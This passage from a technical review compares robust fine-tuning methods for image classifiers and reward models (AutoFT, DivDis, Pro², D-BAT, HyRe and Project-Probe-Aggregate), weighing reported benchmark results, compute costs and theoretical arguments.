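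Choi and colleagues also tested a larger CLIP model on iWildCam. AutoFT scored 52.0 on OOD data and 63.5 on ID data, against 46.0 and 59.9 for FLYP, the previous leader on the public WILDS leaderboard. On FMoW, AutoFT scored 51.8 against the previous best of 50.3, and the results on both datasets were records in early 2024.

The 6-point lead probably overstates how much the learned objective contributed. AutoFT's score includes weight ensembling, and Choi and colleagues do not say whether FLYP's does. On the smaller model, with ensembling for both methods, the lead was 2.2 points. To save compute, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model with loss weights learned on the smaller one, so these weights can evidently carry over to a larger model on the same task.

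### Where the gain comes from

AutoFT searches over many more objectives than the baselines do. It also uses labelled OOD data to choose among them, whereas Choi and colleagues tuned the baselines on ID validation data only. Their additional iWildCam experiments help separate the effects of these two differences.

| Procedure on iWildCam | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.0 |
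| FLYP | 52.2 | 35.6 |
| AutoFT with an ID validation set | 52.3 | 35.8 |
| AutoFT with an OOD validation set | 51.0 | 38.3 |
| AutoFT with an objective learned on FMoW | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| AutoFT with separate settings for each layer | 47.8 | 34.6 |

With an ID validation set, AutoFT did about as well as FLYP on both measures. Switching to OOD validation data added 2.5 points to the OOD score. AutoFT's advantage on this dataset therefore depends on the OOD labels.

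It is less clear that the search over nine losses is essential. A direct test would be to tune FLYP's learning rate and weight decay on the same 1,000 OOD images, but Choi and colleagues do not report one. If FLYP then scored close to 38, the main lesson would be to tune existing methods on OOD data. Another useful comparison would be to add those images to the training set.

The pattern was different on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Average accuracy on two newer versions of its test set was 93.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 95.1% when AutoFT used ID validation images and 95.5% when it used artificially corrupted ones. AutoFT therefore achieved most of its gain without OOD data. Accuracy was only 94.5% with validation images from another source, CINIC, so an OOD validation set is not always better than an ID one. However, each validation set had only 100 images.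 At 95% accuracy, a score based on that many images has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is larger than any of these differences.

Other experiments without OOD data also gave mixed results. With 32 training images per class on a tumour-detection task, AutoFT reached 79.5% and FLYP 76.4%. On three image datasets with no distribution shift, AutoFT came first on one, tied on another and was slightly behind on the third. Choi and colleagues conclude that a learned objective is most useful when the training data leave much of what the model should learn undetermined.

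The learned objective did not transfer well to other tasks. Loss weights learned on FMoW gave an OOD score of 35.5 when used to fine-tune on iWildCam, barely above ordinary fine-tuning. Choi and colleagues reported a similar result in the January 2024 version, where settings learned on CIFAR-10 gave 61.1% OOD accuracy on handwritten digits, slightly below the 62.3% from ordinary fine-tuning. A new task therefore needs its own search and OOD labels.

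Using separate learning rates and penalties for each layer did not help either. It lowered the OOD score to 34.6, which Choi and colleagues attribute to overfitting the small validation set. This reversed their claim in the abstract of the 2023 workshop version that a highly flexible search, including per-layer learning rates, was "especially beneficial".

The choice of search algorithm mattered a lot. With the same compute, TPE reached an OOD score of 38.3 on iWildCam, Bayesian optimisation 36.5, quasi-Monte Carlo search 34.7 and random search 24.5. Random and quasi-Monte Carlo search both ignore the results of earlier trials, so the 10-point gap between them is surprising. It may mean results vary widely from one search to the next, but the comparison includes no confidence intervals.

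AutoFT needed few OOD labels. With 200 validation images, it scored 37.2 on iWildCam, higher than FLYP. The score was highest with 1,000 images and slightly lower with 5,000 and 10,000.

### The cost of the search

Choi and colleagues say the search adds at most 5% to the compute of a standard fine-tuning run on most benchmarks. The January 2024 version gives the calculation for iWildCam, where 500 trials of 10 steps add 5,000 steps to a final run of about 100,000. That calculation assumes 1.3 million training images, roughly the size of ImageNet, but the WILDS version of iWildCam has about 130,000. With batches of 256, 100,000 steps would go through those images almost 200 times. A run of 20 passes would take about 10,000 steps, so the search would add about 50%. The March revision drops the example but keeps the 5% figure.

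The figure is even less accurate for ImageNet, where the search runs 500 trials of 100 steps each, or 50,000 steps in total. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet for 10 passes through the data, which would take about 25,000 steps at AutoFT's batch size of 512. The search would therefore take about twice as many steps as the final run.

These totals leave out the compute used to score each trial and to choose the search's own settings. For iWildCam, Choi and colleagues tried three inner-run lengths and three validation-set sizes, but they also tuned the baselines over 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. AutoFT may therefore use about as much compute as a careful conventional search, but it adds far more than 5% to the compute for a single run.

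### Later work

AutoFT began as a paper at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on distribution shifts. Choi and colleagues posted a longer preprint on 18 January 2024 and revised it on 7 March. AutoFT does not seem to have appeared at a main conference. ML Anthology's *Lee, Yoonho* page, which includes papers from 2026, lists only the workshop version. *Caroline Choi CV* also lists only the workshop paper, under the new name LOFT.

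Later work on robust fine-tuning often uses the same older methods as baselines. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), for example, Yuan and colleagues compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning, WiSE-FT, FLYP and L2-SP on ImageNet. Their method adds a penalty when fine-tuning changes the model's predictions on altered images, and another when the model treats an image and its altered copy differently. They report better ID and OOD results than earlier penalty-based methods across four CLIP models. Their ImageNet comparison does not include AutoFT, so it does not show which of the two methods is better.

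Morelli and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to limit how much fine-tuning activates features that the original model did not use for the same image. Their method works only on CLIP's image encoder, and they report that it matches or exceeds the best earlier results on ImageNet and its shifted test sets.

Spurious features may need a different remedy. *StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method raised worst-group accuracy by 14.3 points on Waterbirds, the bird-and-background test, while other robust fine-tuning methods made performance worse. *StarFT* cites AutoFT, but Choi and colleagues did not test AutoFT on Waterbirds or any similar dataset built around a known spurious feature.

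## What the two methods keep from DivDis and what they change

DivDis, Pro² and AutoFT all use a little extra data to decide something that the training data don't determine. They differ in what that is, how they generate the alternatives and where the extra data come from.

| Question | DivDis | Pro² | AutoFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What range of solutions stays open? | A few heads, usually two | All linear combinations of d directions | Training objectives that weight nine losses differently |
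| What creates the variety? | A penalty when one head's predictions on unlabelled target data give information about another's | A requirement that the directions be orthogonal | The list of losses and a search over their weights |
| What settles the choice? | A few target labels, 16 in most experiments | A few target labels per class, plus a labelled validation set | Scores on a labelled validation set, usually of 1,000 images |
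| Do these data come from the test distribution? | Usually | Yes | Not in the main experiments |

The last row reflects a difference in purpose. DivDis and Pro² use target data to identify which features work in one particular setting. Camelyon17 is an exception for DivDis, because the unlabelled patches came from the benchmark's validation hospital and the test patches from another hospital. AutoFT uses data from one shift to choose a training procedure that should also work under others. Choi and colleagues keep the test distributions out of the search, and suggest making a validation set by dividing existing data by time or place.

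In the Pro² paper, Chen and colleagues describe DivDis and similar methods as building a discrete set of classifiers and then picking one. They argue that adapting to a new setting may need "the expressive power of a continuous set of decision boundaries", which Pro² gets by combining its directions.

The link between DivDis and AutoFT is looser and partly a matter of interpretation. Choi and colleagues say that learned objectives help most under high underspecification, the condition DivDis addresses. AutoFT's search also resembles the second stage of DivDis, except that it chooses among objectives instead of heads. But AutoFT scores each trial model and then discards it, never comparing predictors to see where they disagree, and it finally selects a training procedure rather than an image classifier.

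### Selecting one classifier or blending several

In the worked example for Pro², blending the two learned directions classifies 95% of target examples correctly. A method that had to pick one direction would choose the second and classify about 91% correctly.

Pro² can also blend with negative weights, which lets it reverse a shortcut. Every DivDis head has to fit the source data, so DivDis stays within the near-optimal set of predictors and cannot learn a reversed rule. Pro² can leave that set when a rule that fails on the source data fits the target labels better.

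This flexibility requires more labels. In the bound for DivDis, the number of labels needed to pick the best head grows with the logarithm of the number of heads. Going from 2 heads to 200 only about doubles it, if the gap between the best two heads stays the same and the allowed chance of a mistake is 5%. In the bound for Pro², the number of labels must grow in proportion to the number of directions to keep the variance term constant, so going from 2 directions to 200 takes 100 times as many labels. The bounds measure different things, and the gap between the best two heads will often shrink as more heads are added. Still, the bounds explain why selecting a head can work with a handful of labels and why Pro² needs a short list of directions.

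### The objection to diversification

Selection only works if one of the candidates is good. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied when DivDis and D-BAT produce such a candidate. They assumed that the second stage always picks the best candidate, so any failure they found came from the first stage.

D-BAT, which appeared at about the same time as DivDis, trains separate models one after another. The first is an ordinary model. The second has to fit the source data too, but also pays a penalty on each unlabelled example:

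−log( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models give to each class, so the expression in brackets is the probability that they give different answers. The penalty is lowest when the models disagree on every example. DivDis instead trains the models to make independent predictions, so with two equally common classes they would disagree on half the examples.

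The better aim depends on the spurious ratio, Benoit and colleagues' term for the share of unlabelled examples on which the misleading rule gives the right answer. In the cow and camel example, a head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by ground are independent at a ratio of 0.5, which is ideal for DivDis. At a ratio of 0, every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, so the two heads always disagree. This is ideal for D-BAT, but DivDis penalises this correct pair as heavily as two identical heads. At a ratio of 0.25, the DivDis penalty is about a fifth of what it is at 0.

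Benoit and colleagues proved this pattern for a two-dimensional problem, using a version of DivDis that trains its heads in sequence. At a ratio of 0.5, DivDis recovered the true rule and D-BAT did not. At a ratio of 0, D-BAT recovered the true rule, while DivDis's second head learned a boundary halfway between the true and misleading ones.

They then tested both methods on the stacked digits and photographs, with a complete correlation in the training data and various ratios in the unlabelled data. Each method did best at the predicted ratio and lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy at other ratios. As the ratio approached 1, both fell to chance. Changing the strength of the penalty or the number of hypotheses did not make up for a poor ratio. *Diversify and Disambiguate* had run its own version of this test on unlabelled data with no correlation between digit and photograph, the condition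 in which DivDis performs best.

The effect may be weaker when the source data contain some exceptions, as the original Waterbirds and CelebA training sets do. Chen and colleagues compared DivDis and D-BAT on balanced target sets, which should have favored DivDis, and found that their accuracies were always within a point of each other.

The choice of network also mattered a great deal. Benoit and colleagues tested several architectures and pretraining methods on fully correlated Waterbirds and on Office-Home, a dataset of images of 65 kinds of object in different styles. The best network beat the second best by 10 to 20 points, and ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which network would do best.

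Which network works best can even depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built two unlabelled sets for the same training data and ran D-BAT, but not DivDis, on both. On one set, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% and ResNet18, a standard image network, scored 56.7%. On the other, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and ResNet18 scored 77.0%.

Adding heads didn't close these gaps. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. Extra heads had helped on the collages in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, which had four separate features to find, but Waterbirds has one main shortcut.

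A theoretical result explains why a diversification method can't rely on variety alone. For any n test examples with two possible labels, there are 2n − 1 ways to label them such that any two labellings agree on at most half the examples and none is more accurate than guessing. Something else has to steer the method towards useful rules, and in practice the network and its pretraining do this.

### How far the objection reaches

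Pro² avoids the problem with the spurious ratio because it uses no unlabelled data. Its experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA span the full range of ratios, with 1 for the spurious sets, 0.5 for the balanced sets and 0 for the minority sets. The probe learns from the labels in each set whether to follow the shortcut, ignore it or reverse it.

The point about variety does apply to Pro². Random orthogonal directions are as varied as learned ones but did much worse when target labels were scarce, so Pro² relies on the source labels, as well as its pretrained network, to find useful features.

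AutoFT has no diversity penalty, so the objection applies to it only through the validation set. If every validation cow stood on grass, an objective that made the model rely on grass would score as well as one that made it recognise cows. This is equivalent to a spurious ratio of 1. At lower ratios, AutoFT depends less on the exact ratio than DivDis does, because its validation set is labelled and a model that relies on the ground scores lower with each exception. Choi and colleagues found that the choice of validation set affected the results, but they did not vary the strength of a known shortcut, so their experiments do not show how many exceptions a validation set needs.

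### Hypothesis Reweighting

HyRe (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024), a later method from the same group, is closer to DivDis than AutoFT is, but it blends its heads instead of selecting one. The paper first appeared in December 2024 as *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* and was later retitled *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. The retitled version cites DivDis but not *Project and Probe*.

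The main application is reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers by how well they match people's preferences. Developers usually train these models on judgements pooled from many people. Some users want short answers and others want detail, so a single score can suit the average user but not others.

HyRe attaches 100 small heads to one pretrained network. Each head's prediction is the sum of a trainable part and a fixed part with random weights. Because the fixed parts differ, the trainable parts have to learn different corrections to fit the same data, so the heads can disagree on new inputs. In a reward model with 2 billion parameters, the 100 heads increase the parameter count by only 0.03%.

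Random fixed parts replace the diversity penalty in DivDis. Lee and colleagues report that in early experiments these penalties could overpower the training labels and produce heads that were "diverse but inaccurate". Random fixed parts also remove the need for unlabelled target data during training, so the method no longer depends on the spurious ratio. But they do not guarantee that the heads will differ in useful ways.

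To adapt the model, HyRe counts each head's mistakes on a few labelled examples from the new user or task. If head k makes Lₖ mistakes, its weight is

wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ).

Each extra mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7. After five examples, a head with no mistakes has about 148 times the weight of one that got all five wrong. The final prediction is the weighted average of the heads' predictions, with no further training. Unlike Pro², HyRe cannot give a head negative weight, so it cannot reverse a head's rule.

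Counting mistakes worked better than the usual cross-entropy loss. On a test of whether reward models prefer suitable refusals, ten examples raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% when mistakes were counted, but only to 62.3% with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single mislabelled example can almost eliminate a good head.

### Results of reweighting

RewardBench is a collection of 27 datasets that test whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Lee and colleagues built HyRe on three existing reward models. The last two rows of the table show results for the best possible choice, found using the test answers, so they are upper limits and not achievable results.

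| RewardBench accuracy | Gemma 2B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 84.5% | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| Equal weights | 84.5% | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe, 1 example per dataset | 85.3% | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe, 5 examples per dataset | 86.4% | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| HyRe, 10 examples per dataset | 87.2% | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best single head | 88.6% | 91.8% | 96.4% |
| Best weights | 90.0% | 93.1% | 97.2% |

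Lee and colleagues say that HyRe needs only five examples per distribution to surpass the best earlier reward models at both sizes. For Gemma 2 2B, however, it leads the original model by only 0.1 points, and with one example it scores 1.9 points lower. The original models also had no examples from the test datasets. Ten examples from each of 27 datasets come to 270 labels, although any one user or task would need only its own ten.

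The upper limits support the argument for blending, since the best weights beat the best single head by 0.8 to 1.4 points. Another experiment used realistic numbers of labeled examples, and blending helped with 20 but not with 1. With HyRe's standard weights, average accuracy rose from 92.7% with 1 example to 93.7% with 20. When HyRe put nearly all the weight on one head, it was 92.9% in both cases.

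Reweighting changes a model less than fine-tuning does. On a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, fine-tuning for harmlessness gave 73.3% accuracy on that measure but 32.1% on helpfulness. Reweighting with HyRe raised harmlessness accuracy from 50.9% under equal weights to 57.7%, while helpfulness accuracy fell from 66.3% to 64.2%. Performance on the other measure was maintained or slightly improved only when HyRe adapted to helpfulness, although Lee and colleagues write that HyRe has this effect without limiting the claim to that case.

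HyRe was less useful for the kinds of shift that DivDis, Pro² and AutoFT address. On Camelyon17, it raised accuracy from 71.5% with equal weights to 75.2%, a gain smaller than the reported spread of 5.3 points. HyRe outperformed fine-tuning when 4 or 8 target labels were available, but fine-tuning did better with more labels. DivDis had scored 90.4% using unlabelled patches, although differences in training may account for part of the gap.

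On four other WILDS datasets, including FMoW and iWildCam, reweighting made essentially no difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that these shifts change the structure of the data rather than reflect different valid preferences, so the heads may be unable to represent the right behaviour. AutoFT outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on FMoW and iWildCam, though with a different pretrained model. One plausible reason is that AutoFT changes the whole network, while HyRe can only reweight existing predictors.

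Lee's research has since moved towards another kind of extra information: detailed written feedback, such as error messages and corrections. On a personal homepage, Lee describes work on systems that learn from this feedback, because a single score leaves out much of what it contains.

### Project-Probe-Aggregate

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is not directly related to Pro², though its name suggests an extension. The two papers share no authors, and *Project-Probe-Aggregate* cites neither *Project and Probe* nor *Diversify and Disambiguate*.

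The methods also use projection for opposite purposes. Pro² projects embeddings onto directions that predict the label. Zhu and colleagues take CLIP's embeddings of the class names, such as "waterbird", and remove those directions from the image embeddings. A classifier trained on what remains has to rely more on shortcuts such as the background, so the training images it gets wrong are likely to be the ones where the shortcut predicts the wrong label.

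The "probe" step trains a linear classifier to predict both an image's class and whether the biased classifier got it wrong, with a correction for how common each combination is. The "aggregate" step adds together the weights for each class to give an ordinary classifier. With one version of CLIP, ordinary linear probing had a worst-group accuracy of 7.9% on Waterbirds and 11.9% on CelebA. This method raised those scores to 84.3% and 91.1%, or to 81.6% and 70.0% without the projection.

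The method does not need group labels for training, but Zhu and colleagues chose the final model on both datasets by worst-group validation accuracy. It aims to produce one classifier that works for every group, whereas Pro² adapts to a particular target distribution.
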